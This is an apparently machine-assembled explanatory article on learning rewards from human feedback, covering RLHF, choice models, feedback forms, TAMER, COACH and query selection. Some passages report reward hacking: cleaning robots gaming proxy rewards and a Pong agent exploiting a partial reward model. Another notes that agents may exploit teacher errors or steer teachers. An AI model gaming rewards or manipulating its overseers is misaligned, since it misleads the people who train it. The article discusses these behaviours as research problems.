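# Methods for learning values from human feedback, and how benchmarks compare them

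## What does it mean to learn values from a person in the loop?

Learning values from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's answers during training to estimate what that person wants. The estimate is usually a reward function, which gives each thing the system might do a numerical score for how much the person wants it. Further training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Most of this work is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's objective. Researchers developed the main techniques on simulated robots and video games, and companies later used them to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

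The person is "in the loop" because they give feedback while the system is still training. When someone judges a half-trained robot, their feedback changes how the robot moves an hour later, and therefore what behaviour people judge next.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that someone has already written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F, off at 70°F or above". Training starts with a nearly random policy and adjusts it, over many attempts, towards the choices that brought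 more reward.

Suppose the heater adds two degrees per step and the room loses one degree per step when it is off. If the room starts at 65°F, the policy just given produces the following record.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°F) | 65 | 67 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| Heater | on | on | on | off | off | on |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and any unbroken piece of it is a *segment*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along either one: 4 for the full trajectory, 3 for the segment from step 2 to step 5, and 2 for the segment from step 1 to step 4. Many tasks also use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

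$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here s and a are the state and action at each of the H steps. When γ = 1, the formula is the plain sum used above. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

The same terms apply to language models, with some changes. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the prompt is the state and the entire response is the action. The episode ends after one response, because the response does not determine the next prompt. A single reward for the whole response replaces the sum of rewards over steps.

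### Why people give feedback instead of writing the reward

One line of code can specify the thermostat's reward, but it is much less clear what to write for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, the opening examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "a clean table" in those terms.

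A designer can settle for a simple rule that roughly tracks the goal, but training favors any behavior that scores highly under the rule, including behavior that doesn't serve the goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can score perfectly by closing its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can do well by making more of them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a similar example with numbers, in which cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3. If a designer simplifies this to one point per room, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 points versus 1), although it is worth less (2.5 versus 3). In this example, a simplified reward can be exploited in this way exactly when it ranks some pair of room sets in the opposite order to the true reward.

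People still write rewards by hand, and some recent work tries to help them do it better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a candidate reward function reproduces a person's own ranking of behaviours. In a study with 11 practitioners, those who had the measure reported a lower workload and more often picked reward functions that improved the policy. Language models can also write reward code. Eureka, an early example, has a language model propose reward functions, trains an agent on each, then keeps the best and refines them. According to *RDA* (2026), Eureka often produced misaligned rewards because it relied on coarse reward statistics with no view of the resulting behaviour. RDA adds a model that can interpret images. Both approaches check a written reward against a judgement of the behaviour, whereas feedback methods start from that judgement.

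*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest argument for learning values from a person in the loop. It holds that users often have only an implicit grasp of their objective. Its proposal rests on two assumptions: that a learner can pick up the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, a person can train an agent to do things that the person cannot do. The paper acknowledges that this assumption has exceptions. For example, judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering it, unless the answer comes with an explanation to check.

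A learner could instead watch an expert's demonstrations, but few people can demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an inhuman body ought to move. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to. They also note that an agent trained on feedback may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to influence the teacher towards answers that are easier to satisfy. With feedback, the difficulty therefore shifts from specifying the goal to getting good answers from the teacher, and whether that is an improvement depends on the task.

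### What "value" means here

"Value" has at least two meanings in this field. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards. In ethics, a value is a principle such as honesty or fairness. Lambert observes that papers on RLHF use both senses and do not always distinguish them.

In practice, these methods usually learn what one person wants done in one task, which is more modest than a moral principle. Leike and colleagues consider only a single agent and a single user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to combine them. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged clips of behaviour against it. The "values" in question were the contractors' understanding of that description.

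Some researchers do aim to learn moral values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each value its own reward function and describe a person's value system as a set of weights on those functions. Their method must learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They point out that the rewards other methods learn from feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. A single reward score can show that people prefer one response to another without showing whether they liked its honesty or its tone.

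### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues built the training loop that many later methods modify. It uses two neural networks, a policy and a *reward model*, which is the learner's current estimate of the reward function. Training repeats five steps.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system takes two segments from those trajectories and shows them to the teacher as video clips, each one to two seconds long.
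3. The teacher picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the system drops the pair.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its numbers predict the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to maximise the reward that the model predicts, and the new policy supplies the next trajectories.

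These steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the person's judgments. The reward model is needed because deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score by hand. The model supplies a reward at every step, while the person judges less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The person also judges only the result, leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm to work out which earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment.

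The reward changes while the policy trains on it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. The first comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then roughly halves each time the amount of experience doubles. Standard simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal, so the researchers altered the tasks to make feedback the only guide to what the agent should do.

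To train a thermostat this way, a person would look at pairs of short temperature records and choose one from each pair, rather than write a rule about two degrees. If that person disliked a heater that clicked on and off all night, their choices could reflect that, whereas the hand-written reward doesn't account for clicking.

### From choices to rewards

Fitting a reward model to choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), it gives the probability that the teacher prefers A:

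$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

With more than two options, the denominator sums over all of them, and the formula often goes by the name of Boltzmann choice. The *rationality coefficient* β expresses how reliably the teacher picks the option with the higher return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, vary it to build simulated teachers: β = 0 gives random answers, and as β grows without limit the teacher never errs. (Papers on language models often use the same letter for something else, the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.)

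The two thermostat segments with returns of 3 and 2 differ by 1, so the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + e^−β). This is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.99 at β = 5.

The formula depends only on the difference between the returns. Segments with returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities as segments with returns of 3 and 2, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. They also cannot separate the scale of the reward from β, since doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change any probability. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1 and rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

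In training, the teacher's answers are known, and the procedure searches for rewards that make those answers likely under the formula. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the teacher's answer. Suppose the reward model assigns two segments returns of 3 and 2, with β = 1. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the teacher picks the first segment, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the teacher picks the second. In the second case, the correction to the estimated difference in returns is nearly three times as strong.

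The same example shows how a model can learn rewards for single steps from judgments of whole segments. The two segments share steps 2, 3 and 4, whose rewards cancel, so the comparison depends only on step 5 (70°F, heater off) and step 1 (65°F, heater on). A preference for the first segment, which contains step 5, is therefore evidence that the room at 70°F deserves the higher reward. Thousands of comparisons between segments that overlap and differ in other ways determine the remaining rewards, to the extent that the teacher's answers are consistent.

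Teachers also make mistakes on easy questions, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the difference in returns is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95, so a single careless answer distorts the fit less.

### Online and offline collection

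In *online* collection the queries come from the learner's current behaviour, as in the loop above, while in *offline* collection the learner receives a fixed dataset of comparisons. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalises this contrast for language models. In its offline setting, a starting policy generates all the responses, and the fitted reward model has no influence on the data. In its online setting, each round collects feedback on responses from the latest policy, adds it to the earlier data and refits the reward model, which defines the policy for the next round.

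It matters whether people keep giving feedback during training, because a reward model is most reliable on behaviour similar to what people have judged, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no later comparisons to correct it.

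*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between offline and online collection, called *periodic* collection, in which the learner gathers a large batch of comparisons, retrains, and gathers the next batch with the improved policy. In the paper's experiments, each period covered 400 batches of 64 choices (25,600 in total). Shorter periods work better but require more rounds of retraining from scratch, which the paper's online method avoids by making small updates as the choices come in. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the best online algorithm matched offline training on 200,000. This gain can't be attributed to online collection alone, because the algorithm also used the reward model's uncertainty to select responses and changed the rule for updating the policy. The experiments also used a simulated teacher to make the choices.

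Offline data still has practical advantages, because a team can collect it once, reuse it and run several algorithms on the same comparisons. Practitioners use the terms loosely. Lambert notes that in work on language models, "on-policy" preference data often means data from the same family of models, not necessarily from the exact version in training.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of inferring a reward from a person's behaviour predates putting a person in the training loop. In 2000, Ng and Russell described inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already identifies the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In a second line of work, people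 scored an agent as it acted, notably in TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008. Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues applied that approach to deep neural networks in 2017. By 2019 researchers were applying it to language models, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed the same method with slight differences in data collection. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

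### Four design choices

Any method in this family has to settle what form the feedback takes, how to choose queries, what to assume about the teacher, and what to learn. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons, where other methods ask for ratings, demonstrations or corrections. They chose queries based on disagreement among several copies of the reward model, and they assumed that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model but occasionally answers at random. They fitted a reward model and then trained a policy on it, but a learner can also adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does for language models.

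## What can a person tell the learner, and how does each answer become a reward?

Besides choosing between two clips, people can show a robot what to do, push its arm aside, type an instruction or press the off switch, and each is evidence about the reward they have in mind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting every answer the same way, as a choice that the person made because it tends to lead to a higher reward than the alternatives, even if nobody showed them a list.

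### Every answer as a choice

To interpret an answer, the learner needs a *choice set* C, the options the person could have picked. The set is explicit when the learner shows the options, as with two clips, and implicit when the learner must infer what else the person could have done. The learner also needs a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour, because a reward function scores behaviour, not sentences or button presses. A clip maps to the behaviour it shows. The instruction "avoid the rug" maps to all the paths that stay off the rug, and its value is their average return.

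The teacher then follows the Boltzmann formula, with the sum running over the whole choice set:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\right)}$$

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the candidate reward r. A learner with several candidates starts from a prior probability for each and updates it by Bayes' rule:

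$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

A neural network has too many possible settings to list this way, so training usually fits a single reward model by minimizing the loss −ln P(c | r, C), summed over all answers. For two clips, this is the cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used. As β grows without limit, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's return must be at least as high as that of every other option in the set.

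Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, and their choices fall short of the best return by ε on average. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the probability distributions that fit this description, and in that sense it adds no further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This justifies the formula when the learner knows only the person's average error, but it does not show that real people's errors follow this pattern.

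### Three paths past a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot that has to cross a small grid to a goal, with a rug in the way. In a simplified version, the robot has only three possible paths and the learner considers only three candidate rewards, which give the paths these returns:

| Candidate reward | Over the rug | Around the rug | Never reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
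| Protect the rug | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Take the short way | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep away from the goal | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Let β = 1, and let each candidate start with a probability of one third. The learner shows the teacher "over" and "around", and the teacher picks "around". If the true reward is "protect the rug", the probability of this answer is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Now suppose that the teacher instead demonstrates "around", with all three paths available. The same reward gives this a probability of e³/(e¹ + e³ + e⁰), or 0.84. Doing the same for the other candidates, and dividing by the totals, gives:

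| Candidate reward | Probability of the comparison answer | Posterior | Probability of the demonstration | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Take the short way | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Keep away from the goal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The teacher chose the same path both times, but the demonstration leaves the learner much surer because it also allowed a path that never reaches the goal. The comparison didn't include that path, so someone who wanted the robot kept away from the goal could still have answered "around" as the less bad option. In the demonstration, that person could have stayed away and probably would have, so the probability of "keep away from the goal" falls from 0.39 to 0.09. The two answers are almost equally informative about the rug, since both favour "protect the rug" over "take the short way" by a factor of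 about 3.3.

If the teacher also prefers "around" to "never reaching the goal" in a second comparison, the posteriors become 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07, so in this example two comparisons are slightly more informative than one demonstration.

The extra information in a demonstration depends on the learner correctly guessing the choice set, which it never observes. Suppose a chair blocks the way around, the learner doesn't know this, and the teacher demonstrates "over". A learner that assumes all three paths were open gives "take the short way" a probability of 0.82 and "protect the rug" 0.13. With the correct set of two paths, the figures would be 0.55 and 0.42. The teacher may care about the rug but have had no way to show it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging while a robot wrongly assumes that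 the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack. At worst, such an error moves the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. An explicit set avoids this risk but gives less information per answer.

### What each form asks of the teacher

The table gives the choice set and grounding for each form, largely following Jeon and colleagues, together with what the teacher has to do.

| Form | Choice set | What each option stands for | What the teacher has to do |
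|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The segments on screen | The segment itself | Watch them and pick the better one |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have produced | The trajectory itself | Perform the task close to optimally |
| Correction | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push | Notice the fault in time and know which way to push |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on | Watch and react in time |
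| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment | Write a reward and check it in known conditions |
| Language | The instructions that make sense for the task | An even mix of the trajectories that fit the words | Put the wish into words |

**Comparisons and rankings.** If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on the rug, and the learner treats each answer as a hard constraint, then comparing two clips only splits the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) contrasts this with a demonstration, which shows what the person would do at every time step.

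Several variants collect more information per query. The teacher can pick the best of several options or rank them all. For a full ranking, the usual Plackett-Luce model treats the order as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of those left. Under "protect the rug", the order "around, over, never" has a probability of 0.844 × 0.731, or 0.617, and the loss is the sum of the losses for the two choices. Ranking takes more mental effort, although with text the teacher has to read the prompt only once for all the responses. The teacher can also state how strong a preference is, for instance with a slider, and the learner then needs a choice model that predicts strength as well as direction.

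**Ratings.** A numerical score fits the framework less well, because a score of 7 does not stand for any particular behaviour. The common treatment is regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the score y by minimising the squared error:

$$\left(y - \hat{R}(\tau)\right)^2$$

If the scores are ordered labels such as "bad", "good" and "very good", the learner can instead estimate the thresholds on the return at which the teacher moves from one label to the next. Ratings can give the reward a zero point, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot, but only if the teacher uses the scale consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this need for consistency the main burden of ratings, since the teacher judges each segment without another to compare it with. They also report that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with those from rankings, for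 both human and AI annotators. A learner that combines the two should therefore not treat them as measures of the same thing.

A *reward sketch* is a more detailed kind of rating. The person watches a recording and uses the mouse to draw a curve that is higher where things are going well. This gives the learner a target for every time step, so it no longer has to work out which part of the segment led to the score.

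**Demonstrations.** The loss for a demonstrated trajectory τ_D has two parts:

$$-\beta R(\tau_D) + \ln \sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}$$

Minimising the first part raises the return of what the teacher did, and minimising the second lowers the returns of all trajectories, most strongly those with the highest returns under the current model. The sum is hard to compute in practice because four possible moves over 20 steps give more than a trillion sequences, so methods estimate it from a sample of trajectories or approximate it near the demonstration. For the three paths past the rug, the losses are 0.17 for "protect the rug", 1.35 for "take the short way" and 2.17 for "keep away from the goal", so a learner that keeps a single estimate would choose the first.

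A demonstration also has to be close to the best the teacher could want, which Bıyık considers rare, partly because remote controls are awkward to use. A low β allows for random slips, but it doesn't help when the controls bias every demonstration in the same direction, because the learner then treats a limit of the controls as the teacher's preference.

**Corrections.** A robot arm is moving along a path τ_R when someone pushes it by an amount Δq. The push lasts an instant, and the learner has to decide what whole path the person was asking for. Jeon and colleagues use a grounding from earlier work on physical interaction:

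$$\psi(\Delta q) = \tau_R + A^{-1} \Delta q$$

The matrix A links neighbouring time steps, so the path bends smoothly before and after the push instead of jumping at one point, while its start and end stay fixed. The loss has the same form as for demonstrations, but with a sum over possible pushes. Unlike a demonstration past the rug, a correction gives no information about whether the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because every bent path still ends there.

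The person can also supply a complete improved path, which the learner may treat as a comparison in which the person preferred the new path to the old one. Both kinds of correction take less skill than a demonstration from scratch but more effort than watching clips. Some systems use only the fact that the person stepped in, and give the robot a fixed penalty each time. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that this discards information about how the person changed the behaviour.

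**Switching the agent off.** When a person switches the robot off at time t, the learner infers that they preferred it to stay where it was from then on rather than finish what it was doing. The loss is the same as for an ordinary comparison between those two trajectories. In the rug example, suppose the robot heads for the rug, the teacher switches it off, and stopping has the same return as never reaching the goal. The posteriors are 0.21 for "protect the rug", 0.04 for "take the short way" and 0.75 for "keep away from the goal". The learner has good evidence against "take the short way", but it favours "keep away from the goal" because the teacher could not use the switch to ask for the path around. Kaufmann and colleagues class emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, too sparse to train a reward model alone.

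### A hand-written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a learner must still infer what a designer wants even when the designer has written a reward function. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test sites contain no lava, so she never thinks about it. When the robot later meets lava, the terrain classifier returns something meaningless, and the robot drives into it.

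Their proposal is to treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants. She could have written many rewards, and she picked one that made the robot behave well in the places she had in mind. If r̃ is the reward she wrote, called the *proxy*, and r is the true one, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \mid \tilde r, \text{training environment}\right]\right)$$

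The expectation is the true return of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. No path there crosses lava, so true rewards that differ only in how they score lava all make Alice's choice equally likely. The learner's assumptions about lava therefore don't change, and it has no reason to treat the proxy's omission of lava as a sign that Alice is indifferent to it. Its uncertainty is largest where Alice's testing gave no information. A cautious planner can then avoid places where the remaining candidate rewards disagree.

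Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid. An agent that took the proxy literally went straight through the lava, while one that treated the proxy as evidence went around. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but at test time one classified some squares as grass and the other classified them as the target. The literal agent went to those squares, while the cautious agent chose a target that both sensors identified. The same caution would presumably also keep a robot away from harmless but unfamiliar terrain.

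Computing the posterior exactly is hard because the denominator requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. One approximation samples a limited number of these rewards. In another, the agent computes how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if a teacher had demonstrated it β times. With β = 5, Alice's reward counts as five demonstrations. The method treats a written reward as a statement about good behaviour in the conditions its author considered, so the designer has to tell the learner what those conditions were.

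*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows the candidates for the true reward to include rewards that the designer could not have written. The learner can therefore consider distinctions that the proxy has no terms for.

### Instructions in words

Language also has an implicit choice set, the other things the person might have said. Taken literally, "keep off the rug" permits a robot to stand still for ever. People don't usually mean that, and the framework can explain why a listener wouldn't infer it. Suppose the only other instruction available was "stay where you are". Under the reward "keep away from the goal", staying put has a return of 3, while "keep off the rug" averages 2 over the two paths it permits. Someone with that reward would say "stay where you are" about 73% of the time, so hearing "keep off the rug" is evidence against that reward.

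Linguists call this *pragmatic* reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula for language is equivalent to rational speech acts, a standard model of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare interpreting a written reward to pragmatic reasoning, as when a listener who hears that some apples are red infers that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so.

Language is easy for the teacher, but the learner has to link the words to behaviour. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the choice probability, but the learner can't compute it until it knows which trajectories fit each sentence. To get around this, some researchers extract a simpler signal from the text, such as whether a remark is positive or negative. Others have a language model rewrite the code of a reward function in response to comments. Bıyık describes a model that links remarks, such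 as a request for larger slices, to changes in the robot's trajectory. The person needs to watch only one clip, and the aspect they choose to talk about is a clue to what matters.

ReWiND, a recent method from the same group, trains a reward model to predict from a video and an instruction how much of the task the robot has completed. The model is trained by regression on recorded demonstrations, where progress rises from frame to frame. Demonstrations contain no failures, so ReWiND creates some by playing part of a video backwards. A robot reaching for a cup then appears to drop it, and the target for progress falls, say from 4/6 to 2/6. Videos paired with the wrong instruction get a target of zero. For a new task the person supplies only a description, though someone must first have recorded demonstrations of other tasks in the same setting.

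### Live praise and blame

In an older approach, modelled on animal training, a person watches the agent act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The simplest method feeds these signals to a reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards. This tends to fail because an agent praised for part of a task may learn to keep repeating that part. Two better-known methods, TAMER and COACH, treat the signal as a comment on the agent's action but interpret that comment differently.

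TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the person's signal as something to predict. The agent keeps an estimate Ĥ(s, a) of the signal it would get for action a in state s. At each time step it does the following:

1. If a signal h has arrived, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the earlier action.
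2. It adjusts the weights of its model in proportion to that error, which amounts to minimising the squared error.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before judging it, so the best action is the one the trainer would praise most. The agent therefore doesn't add up future signals. Silence doesn't change what the agent has learned, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

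When actions come faster than people can respond, the agent divides each signal among recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted it. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone spread each signal evenly over the period between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. The best automated methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but made no progress in their first hundred games or more. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, believing they couldn't improve the agent further. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a later version of TAMER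 with a deep neural network, whose agent outperformed its trainers. That result gives some support to Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is often easier than doing.

TAMER works best if the trainer's response to a given action in a given state stays the same, but Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every group saw the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but took a detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to its first step was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after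 good behaviour. Workers praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, so a model that predicts their response from the state and action alone can't account for the difference.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in response, reads the signal as an estimate of the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

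Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and then follows its current policy π, while V is the expected return if it follows π from the start. The difference measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three routes have returns of 0, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the route worth 0, the route worth 2 has an advantage of about 2. Once the agent almost always takes the route worth 3, the route worth 2 has an advantage of about −1. When the agent has fully adopted the best route, that route's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without undoing what the agent has learned.

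With this reading, the agent needs no reward model. The signal f takes the place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update with step size α:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. In the real-time version of COACH, the agent applies each signal to what it did a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to older actions. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of six 33-millisecond steps, about 0.2 seconds. A delay of one step, just over a second, worked in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH to deep networks.

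On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer first praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying beside a ball, then praised it once more in a similar situation, and the robot drove off. The single signal was weaker than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for that action. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. But the trainer, a co-author of the paper, deliberately used teaching strategies that suit COACH, so the test is better evidence of how TAMER can fail than of how often it would fail with an ordinary user.

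MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum if the trainer's signal matches the advantage or Q. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under each of the three types of signal they examined, including advantage feedback. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges for all three.

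Jeon and colleagues account for the trainer's expectations while still learning a reward. They treat praise as standing for what the robot did, and blame as standing for what the trainer had expected it to do. If the true reward is "protect the rug" and the robot goes around, the probability of praise is 0.88 when the trainer expected it to go over the rug, and 0.5 when the trainer expected it to go around. The learner usually can't observe what the trainer expected, so it has to estimate it.

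### Combining answers

The learner can multiply the probabilities of the teacher's answers, whatever form each answer takes, if the answers are independent once the reward is fixed. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate weightings. A hand-written reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the remaining ones brought the arm too close to the person in new environments. One improved path and one comparison then narrowed the set to weightings that all produced the best path in all four environments. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the learner would need more answers from a real one.

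The independence assumption fails when the person can choose which form of feedback to use. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it reveals that no correction seemed good enough. Jeon and colleagues model this as a choice between forms followed by a choice within the form, with a separate rationality coefficient for each stage. In their simulation, a robot had to reach a goal near lava. When every available correction led through lava, a learner that accounted for the choice of form inferred with more confidence that lava was bad than a learner that ignored that choice. When the simulated person picked the form at random, assuming that the choice was deliberate made the learner's estimate considerably worse.

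## How does the learner choose its next question?

A thousand recorded segments make almost half a million possible pairs, and a person may have time to compare only a few hundred of them. The learner's *acquisition rule* determines which pairs the person sees, and its *feedback budget* is the number of queries it may make. The learner can reach the same reward function with fewer queries if its rule avoids pairs that add no information.

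Ideally the learner would plan a whole series of questions, but Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Most learners choose greedily instead, taking the best question available now:

1. Draw a pool of candidate pairs at random from the available behaviour.
2. Use the current reward model, or several of them, to predict the teacher's answer to each pair.
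3. Give each pair a score under the acquisition rule.
4. Show the teacher the pairs with the highest scores.
5. Update the reward models with the answers and start again.

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate queries as they showed to the teacher. Bıyık and colleagues used simpler rewards, weighted sums of a few features, and searched a pool of 500,000 queries.

### Scoring a pair

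Suppose the learner has M reward models that it considers equally likely. In the rug example these would be the candidate rewards. With neural networks they are usually an *ensemble*, several networks that each train on a different resample of the same answers. Model i gives a probability p_i that the teacher will prefer segment A to segment B, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction, in bits, is its entropy:

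$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

This is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer.

*Random sampling* gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It needs no predictions and is the baseline for judging every other rule.

*Ensemble disagreement* favours pairs on which the models' predictions differ most, measured by their variance:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

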